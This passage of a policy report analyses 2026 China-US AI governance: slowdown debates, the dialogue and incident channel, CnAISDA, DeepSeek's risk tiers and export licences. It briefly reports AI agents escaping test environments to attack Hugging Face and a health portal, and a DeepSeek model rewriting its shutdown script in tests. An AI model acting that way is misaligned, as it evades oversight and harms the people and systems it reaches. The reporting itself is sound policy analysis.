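1. American companies are ahead, but Chinese companies are catching up.
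2. A general slowdown would make it harder for anyone to change that order.
3. The chip controls would continue during the slowdown. Chinese laboratories would face two restraints, and American ones only one.
4. American companies could use the time to strengthen their hold on the market and shape the rules.
5. Whatever its authors intend, the plan would therefore keep the United States in first place.

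The third step is the strongest because Amodei openly wanted to preserve the American lead. Global Times also had some reason to doubt the companies' sincerity, since it found that they were calling for restraint while still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to go public. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because it could lose to a rival that didn't slow down.

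The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed claimed that "slow down" and "no moratorium" were two versions of the same policy, because both aimed to contain China. They had some evidence, since Johnson rejected a moratorium because of China, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also stressed the need to stay ahead of it. But counting both slowing down and speeding up as containment weakens the argument, because then no American position on the pace of AI could count against it.

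### Would a fairer slowdown satisfy Beijing?

Beijing would still have some objections, though fewer, to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, that inspectors could verify, and that had nothing to do with chip controls.

| Objection | What would be left of it |
|---|---|
| Chip controls hold China back | Nothing if Washington lifted them, but most of it if Washington merely kept them under a separate policy |
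| American companies wouldn't really slow down | Little, if inspectors had enough access |
| Americans would write the rules | Little, if China helped to negotiate them, though it might still want a larger role for the UN |
| The slowdown would freeze the present ranking | It depends on the kind of slowdown |
| China needs to develop AI quickly | All of it |

Whether the fourth objection holds depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose an American laboratory scores 100 on a capability scale, a Chinese one scores 94, and each gains 12 points a year. The Chinese laboratory is six months behind. If both agree to work at half speed, the gap is still six points, but the Chinese laboratory is now a year behind. If they agree instead that nobody may go above 100, the Chinese laboratory catches up in six months.

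Slowing AI development therefore protects the leader's advantage, whereas a cap on AI capability lets the country behind catch up. The conditional ban that Andrew Yao signed in 2025 is a cap, because it forbids superintelligence but leaves both countries free to develop AI up to that point. The containment argument is much weaker against that proposal than against Amodei's. But Americans who fear a Chinese lead have reason to worry about a cap, because it would let China draw level.

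To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need to know where China's largest data centres are and which chips they contain. If some of those chips had reached China illegally, Beijing would be giving Washington evidence of the smuggling it wants to stop. China could open its data centres more easily if the chip controls were lifted first, but military secrecy would still be an obstacle. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, doubts that the two countries can be open with each other about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities in the near term, citing problems of verification and a lack of trust.

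The last objection in the table would apply even to a perfectly fair agreement. China wants AI throughout its economy by 2035, and a slowdown could delay that whatever happened in America. Guo did not offer to slow down on better terms, so there is no sign that chips were the only obstacle.

### What the minister of state security fears

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin issued another official warning in an essay on social media. Chen, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. He accused "certain nations", apparently the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

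Chen was mostly worried about what people might do with AI. He wrote that it could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security" in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives". He said some countries and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.

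In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke compares these fears with Silicon Valley's. She writes that Chen's first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could destroy social stability, that his second was cyberthreats, and that he didn't mention human extinction. The passages that The Korea Times quotes fit her description, because they all describe hostile people using AI and none describes loss of control.

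Chen's ministry is responsible for catching spies and preventing subversion, so he would probably put those dangers first even if he also feared superintelligence. His list doesn't represent the whole government's view, since one day after his essay the regulators' experts released Framework 3.0, which discusses risks to human survival. His essay is better evidence of how the security services would see a slowdown. If rival states can already use AI to break into Chinese networks, a security minister will want stronger Chinese AI to find the weaknesses first, and he'll be suspicious of any proposal that delays it.

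### The government talks since 2024

Beijing has been much more willing to talk about AI risks than to accept limits. The talks have continued through a change of American president and several rounds of export controls.

| Date and place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials of both governments | First intergovernmental meeting on AI risks and global rules |
| November 2024, Peru | Xi and Biden | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
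| 2025, Busan | Xi and Trump | General promise to continue cooperation |
| May 2026, Beijing | Xi and Trump | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
| September 2026, United States | He Lifeng and Bessent | Talks on AI alongside trade negotiations |
| September 2026, Washington | Xi and Trump | Channel for AI incidents, and another exchange planned for November |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi and Trump | "Joint guardrails", without published details |

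In May 2026 the American side mainly wanted to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep such models from non-state actors, and Guo confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Both governments can share Bessent's aim without giving up anything they want for themselves.

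Reports disagree about whether the dialogue first met in September or November, but September is better supported. UDN reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the first round in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places AI talks alongside that month's trade consultations. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American announcement after the summit referred to the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* says the inaugural talks would take place in November, which is right if one counts from the summit, where the leaders formally established the dialogue. Neither count includes the Geneva meeting between Biden administration officials and their Chinese counterparts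 two years earlier.

### A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about ordinary AI

Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese Foreign Ministry used "AI" in its own statement, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which quotes both versions.

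The American name for the dialogue is misleading for anyone interested in a ban, because Trump and his officials use "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, including today's chatbots. The dialogue may deal only with hacking and faulty software. Similarly, an American official who says that the presidents discussed superintelligence may mean only that they discussed AI.

On 28 September Guo called the dialogue "an important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. He used the Chinese name and repeated that the UN should have a central role.

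### How the incident channel might work

The channel is the most practical result of the September summit, and it deals with a real danger. Xiao Qian has warned that a government could mistake an accident caused by an AI agent for a deliberate attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that the US and China would each first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach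 both leaders.

Suppose a Chinese AI agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital. The company behind it tells its regulator, and within hours the regulator tells Washington that nobody ordered an attack. American officials might not believe this, because a government that had attacked on purpose could use the same channel to call it an accident. The reports would therefore need enough technical detail for the other side to check them, and sharing that detail might reveal company or military secrets.

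Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to go further in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote after the September talks that time had been short and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems at the next round. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces the account's list of possible subjects. The first was a common scale of risk, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. The second was rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The third was a larger role for other countries in discussions about AI.

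These would be useful first steps towards a red line, since two governments can't forbid "serious loss of control" until they agree on what it is. But a government would learn about an accident from the reports after it happened, and a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody able to send one.

### What happened in Shenzhen and afterwards

Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is closer to a limit than a hotline is, because a government that sees a bad result could stop the release. But exchanging testing methods doesn't oblige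 either government to stop one.

At their meeting on 19 November, Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This was Beijing's standing position. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" too, but that the "problem is, it may be too super". Neither the content of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them was public, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

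Bessent described a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans to take part in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but names no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The same Czech report raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, an army could let AI choose thousands of targets and still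 claim that a human was involved.

The two leaders may also have talked about superintelligence in the stricter sense. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed it with great interest but hadn't gone into a definition, so he could have meant any AI. None of these reports says that the two leaders discussed a pause or a ban. Trump was unlikely to propose either, since at the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

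BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the meeting. Xi still met Trump and talked about AI safety. Beijing evidently doesn't insist that Washington lift the controls before they discuss risks, though it might make demands in return for a slowdown.

No public report has confirmed that the planned November round of the dialogue took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the caption to an essay by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, based on reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and He didn't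 appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Quiet talks between lower-ranking officials are still possible.

### Chinese advisers give a different reason

Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If the companies did slow down, that weakens Global Times' claim that they weren't serious, though outsiders mostly can't verify this.

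Two days later, several prominent Chinese experts discussed the idea at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who once led a study session on AI for the Politburo and sits on a national advisory committee, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold AI back over any single concern. Gao wasn't announcing government policy, but his reason has nothing to do with chips or American motives, so it supports the suspicion that Beijing would hesitate over a slowdown even on fair terms.

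Gao objected to slowing AI in general, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. An AI that designs its own successor might well do both, so his exception could cover much of what Amodei wants to slow down.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. That comparison may imply stricter rules than he intended, because regulators don't let an airliner carry passengers until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe. A similar rule for superintelligence would be close to the conditional ban. Gong also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and asked the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident.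 Triolo had said that the channel Xi and Trump agreed on would need both.

Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, said it is difficult to restrict only the dangerous systems because companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. In July he had told the *People's Daily* that the world must avoid a stage in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. DonanımHaber reported that he told the forum self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but he didn't think slowing development was the main answer. But if companies can't predict which models will cross their limits, a regulator may have to hold back some harmless models to stop the dangerous ones in time.

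## Do the researchers' warnings influence policy?

Chinese officials now describe the danger of AI much as the country's worried scientists do, but they haven't adopted the ban on superintelligence that some of those scientists want. The table compares statements by the researchers who have warned most openly, such as Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, with statements by diplomats and passages from policy documents.

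| | Researchers who warn | Diplomats | Policy documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Named, with a petition against building it | Not named | Not named, though TC260 describes an AI that leaps in intelligence and seeks power |
| Human extinction | Named | Not named, though Zhang Hanhui spoke of a "disaster for human civilization" | Not named, though Framework 3.0 mentions risks to human survival |
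| Remedy | Proof of safety before building, and red lines | UN rules, guardrails and open technology | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and limits on AI agents |
| Stopping development | Yes, for superintelligence, until it is safe | Not on offer | Not on offer, though some texts ask for ways to interrupt a single system |

### Why don't officials offer to stop?

Researchers and policymakers differ most over whether to stop developing superintelligence. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can keep under control. An official who believes this could accept everything Zeng says about how AI might escape and still ask only for better monitoring. The case for a ban also depends on believing that nobody might be able to correct the first serious failure.

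Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and that they differ in how they frame and rank them. That may be true of experts, but ministers are also responsible for economic growth. If the government agreed with a professor's petition against superintelligence, ministers, not the professor, would have to find another source of growth.

Bargaining gives officials another reason to keep quiet. A government willing to stop would probably want something in return, such as an end to chip controls, and it would be foolish to offer the concession in a speech without getting anything for it. The diplomats' silence is therefore weaker evidence of refusal than it appears, though it isn't evidence of willingness either.

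### Which official posts do the researchers hold?

Zeng and Xue Lan have both worked on the national committee that advises the government on AI governance. Xue has chaired it, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In 2021, the committee published the science ministry's ethical norms, which call for AI to always remain under human control.

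Responsible AI UK's online profile *Professor Yi Zeng* lists Zeng as a board member of the committee and of the AI subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee. He also directs a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that an AI more intelligent than people does what they intend. These posts let him advise officials and help write principles, but not issue rules or close laboratories.

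Singer and colleagues write that Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works like an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing, which has the same administrative rank as a province, and that it appears to evaluate Chinese models. Those evaluations would give Zeng test results to show officials, as well as arguments. But nobody has reported that a bad result from the institute delayed a model's release.

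Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter in 2024 that had nothing to do with AI safety. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Yao said people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." A scientist whom Xi had just honoured could say this at one of China's most prominent AI conferences, so the subject was clearly not taboo.

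### How did CnAISDA come about?

The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of a wish to have a Chinese counterpart to the institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, it developed roughly as follows:

1. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, in response to comments by Max Tegmark.
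2. In July the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight. Some people took this as a sign that the leadership cared about the most advanced models.
3. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.
4. In September Zeng gave a speech at the UN with a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the association's present Chinese name.
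5. In February 2025 the association made its public debut in Paris, at a side event of the AI Action Summit.

The network brings together existing institutions, so the government didn't have to choose between them. They include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or speak for industry. Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The network's best-known experts are Yao, Xue and Zeng. Fu Ying isn't named on its website but has promoted it in public.

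The association lacks most of what makes the British institute useful. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain had set up its institute with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Some of the association's members test models, but the association itself doesn't, and it appears to have no power over companies. Fu says the government supported its creation. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government, though they think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency.

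They conclude that the association mainly represents China abroad, and that the government probably backed it to take part in international discussions. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

CnAISDA was almost certainly founded in February 2025, the month of the Paris event. Fu discussed its launch in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February. MIRI dates the founding to June, but it cites the Carnegie study, which came out on 16 June, and may have confused the study's date with the launch date. No other evidence of a June founding is known.

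### Have officials borrowed the scientists' words?

Xi's call in October 2023 for AI to remain under human control is a plausible example of researchers influencing policy. Xue's committee had used almost the same words two years earlier, and it had a direct route into government. The timing is consistent with influence, but "human control" is an obvious thing to ask for. The scientists may also have been following the leaders. In 2019, Fu led work on AI principles that included making AI safe and controllable, and party leaders have long used a very similar phrase.

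Singer and colleagues see another possible sign of influence in the language of early warning. At the Paris launch, CnAISDA circulated a text calling for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten human existence. Two months later the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary asked for systems of risk warning. A longer timeline makes the connection look weaker:

| Date | Source | What it asked for |
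|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun at the UN | "Effective risk warning and response mechanisms" for AI |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | Monitoring and early warning of biological dangers |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA | Early warning of AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "Technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" for AI |
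| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI |

Officials were using this vocabulary before the scientists' network existed. The Politburo's summary, as quoted in the study, also leaves out the most distinctive parts of the Paris text: the thresholds, the red lines and the reference to existential risk. The thresholds appear only in the English version of that text. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but sets no fixed level at which a government would have to act. The scientists may well have helped to persuade leaders that AI belonged among the dangers that need early warning, but the shared vocabulary doesn't prove that they did.

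Scientists have had a clearer effect on a company. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on the risks of its most powerful models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. That reference is stronger evidence of influence than the order of events alone would be.

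About a week earlier, Concordia had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. The result may have added to the pressure on DeepSeek, but the company had probably been working on its 12-page policy for longer than a week.

Real incidents may have influenced officials more than any speech. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that get around their test environments and attack real systems outside, The Standard reports. Scientists had warned about such behaviour for years, but Wang spoke after it had happened. In July, OpenAI's agents got around their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems.

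Whether officials listen to researchers may also depend on how strong they believe China is. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing uses technology to promote growth when it feels behind, and tightens control when it feels strong. The events of 2023 fit this pattern better than they fit a simple account in which scientists warn and officials respond. Three Chinese experts signed the statement on extinction that May, and Zeng addressed the Security Council in July. But that same month, after ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were, regulators issued rules on generative AI that were less restrictive than their own draft. The rules are an imperfect test, because they were mostly about political content.

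The two explanations are compatible, since confidence may make leaders more willing to listen when scientists describe a danger. But Singer and Sheehan say that confidence and growth began to diverge in 2025, when Chinese models were strong and the economy was weak. Their theory therefore doesn't clearly predict what Beijing will do next.

### Would China coordinate, or is it looking after its image?

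MIRI's memo of July 2026 gives the most hopeful reading. It lists statements by Xi, Premier Li Qiang, diplomats and scientists as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", and traces China's willingness to engage back to 2017. The memo's strength is the number and rank of the speakers. Li, the second most powerful person in the party, said in July 2025 that countries should agree on a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". The 2023 Initiative supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. These repeated calls suggest that China's government wants at least some rules.

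However, MIRI's memo lists Zeng's fear of extinction alongside Xi's call for emergency response, although only Xi can commit the state. A reader could easily conclude that the Chinese government fears extinction and wants to act on it. The memo also says that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes Xue only as complaining that international efforts are fragmented. Better evidence of Xue's concern is that he signed two of the first three IDAIS statements and co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks. The memo shows that China wants to coordinate on something, but it contains no Chinese offer to stop building anything.

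Pekingnology collected reactions from Americans who saw danger in the kind of cooperation that Senator Sanders' panel discussed in April. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board called Sanders' idea a dangerous "fantasy" and wrote that Zeng and Xue had argued for involving the UN in creating guardrails. Fox News said Sanders was facing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard.

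Parts of this criticism are misdirected. Zeng and Xue are academics who advise the government, not officials who can negotiate for it. In Pekingnology's transcript, Xue mentions the UN's AI bodies as part of an international effort that hasn't worked well enough, and neither man asks the UN to write the rules.

The critics argue that if American laboratories slowed down because Chinese professors sounded sincere, and Chinese laboratories carried on, the professors' sincerity would protect nobody. This is a serious argument for demanding verification, but it doesn't justify refusing to talk, because the two governments can't agree on verification without talking.

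Bessent himself later helped lead such talks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that Washington had set up an AI dialogue with China. He wanted the two countries to combine competition with responsible leadership, which is similar to Xue's proposal for "safe zones" within the rivalry. No evidence links the change to the panel, and Bessent may not have changed his mind about who should set the standard.

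A more suspicious reading is that Beijing tolerates the warnings because they improve its image abroad. CnAISDA's website is only in English, which fits this reading well. Xiaomeng Lu, in DigiChina's collection, writes that Chinese leaders have a growing incentive to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns, particularly in countries where Chinese companies want to sell AI. Customers there may trust a Chinese model more if China appears to take safety seriously.

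Concern for China's image abroad can't be the whole explanation, because leaders have used similar language at home. The Politburo's study session was a party meeting, and the Chinese version of CnAISDA's launch text also mentions existential risk. But a government could support sincere scientists for the sake of its reputation, so their sincerity doesn't establish what the government would do.

### What has China done that costs something?

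A better test is whether a government or company does things it would avoid if it didn't take the danger seriously. Any government can call for human control, whatever it intends, but a developer that delays a finished model loses revenue and may lose its lead.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

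The Chinese record up to early December 2026 is thinner:

| Costly act | What has been documented in China |
|---|---|
| Delaying a model because it might escape control | No reported case |
| Mandatory tests for dangerous abilities before release | None in force, though a mandatory standard for AI agents is being drafted |
| Removing a dangerous ability | Alibaba and Tencent models with weaker hacking skills |
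| Restricting open models | DeepSeek's conditions, not yet applied, and draft export licences |
| Accepting inspection by outsiders | No reported case |

**Tests before release.** China already requires evaluations of AI services for the public, but these mainly check content. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and invented facts rather than loss of control. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted after Xi's speech that companies would soon face more testing of what their models can do before release. Such tests would take companies time and money, particularly if a bad result could stop a launch.

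Chinese developers publish few safety test results voluntarily. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control together for an advanced text model.

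Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed voluntary safety commitments by mid-2025, according to Singer and colleagues, and Xue told the Sanders panel he had helped organise an updated version. SemiAnalysis's count shows that such promises may change little that the public can see. This doesn't mean Chinese companies are less careful than American ones, because they may have run tests privately and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

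**Open models.** DeepSeek's December policy could become the most expensive commitment by a Chinese laboratory. The company sorts each new model by its abilities in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Russian edition of *Inc.* describes three levels:

- **L1** models are weaker than the best open models in the area concerned. DeepSeek can publish their weights after standard checks.
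- **L2** models match or beat the best open models but not the best closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or beat the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek has to show a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights. Otherwise it may delay the model, replace it or limit some of its abilities.

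This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the 2025 petition does, but only when DeepSeek wants to publish the weights. The company could still train an L3 model and use it internally, or sell access online, which it assesses separately. DeepSeek documents the safety margin itself, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so outsiders may have to take its word for it.

The levels are also relative to what other available models can do. If a rival published an open model that was very good at breaking into banks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 for cyberattacks, even if it would have been L3 a year before. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that the weaker model gives criminals little extra help because they already have the better one. That argument doesn't work for loss of control, because every new model that might escape adds to the risk.

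DeepSeek hasn't yet withheld a model under the policy. If it does, its motive may be unclear. DeepSeek owes much of its popularity to open weights, and customers who want to run a model on their own computers could move to Alibaba or Moonshot AI. But withholding the weights would also push some customers towards DeepSeek's paid online service. Delaying both the weights and the online service would be much stronger evidence that the company feared the model.

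Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced abilities to carry out cyberattacks. This may make the models less useful to some legitimate customers, such as security companies. The reduction is a precaution against criminals, and would do little to keep a model under control if the model had goals of its own.

The government's main move on open models came from the commerce ministry. In July 2026 it discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. On 16 October it proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it passed any one of three thresholds:

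- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, or weights. Four Chinese models had passed this mark.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The licences were only a draft, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once.

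The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". The ministry used this familiar phrase to justify a trade measure. An export licence doesn't limit what a laboratory may train or run inside China, where an escaped model would be just as dangerous. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on advanced models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The July talks support this view, because they also covered punishments for leaking AI technology and limits on who may invest in Chinese start-ups.

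The rules may also do little harm to open models. They would not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now.

The proposal could still matter for a ban on superintelligence. A government that wanted to enforce one would need to know which companies were training the largest models and choose a measurable threshold. China is now building a register and has proposed thresholds, one of which is set at the same amount of computing power as in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It could later apply them to training instead of exports, though no official has suggested this.

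**Inspection.** Unlike Anthropic, China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to CNA. The British AI Security Institute has tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but it didn't need China's agreement because the model is open. The incident channel with Washington is meant for warning the other side about serious incidents, and doesn't let either side look for them.

The understanding on human involvement in military AI that Bessent described in November is far from a verifiable limit, since neither government has written it down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A written limit would slow those decisions somewhat, and foreign inspectors would have to see enough of the military's command systems to know whether it was complying.
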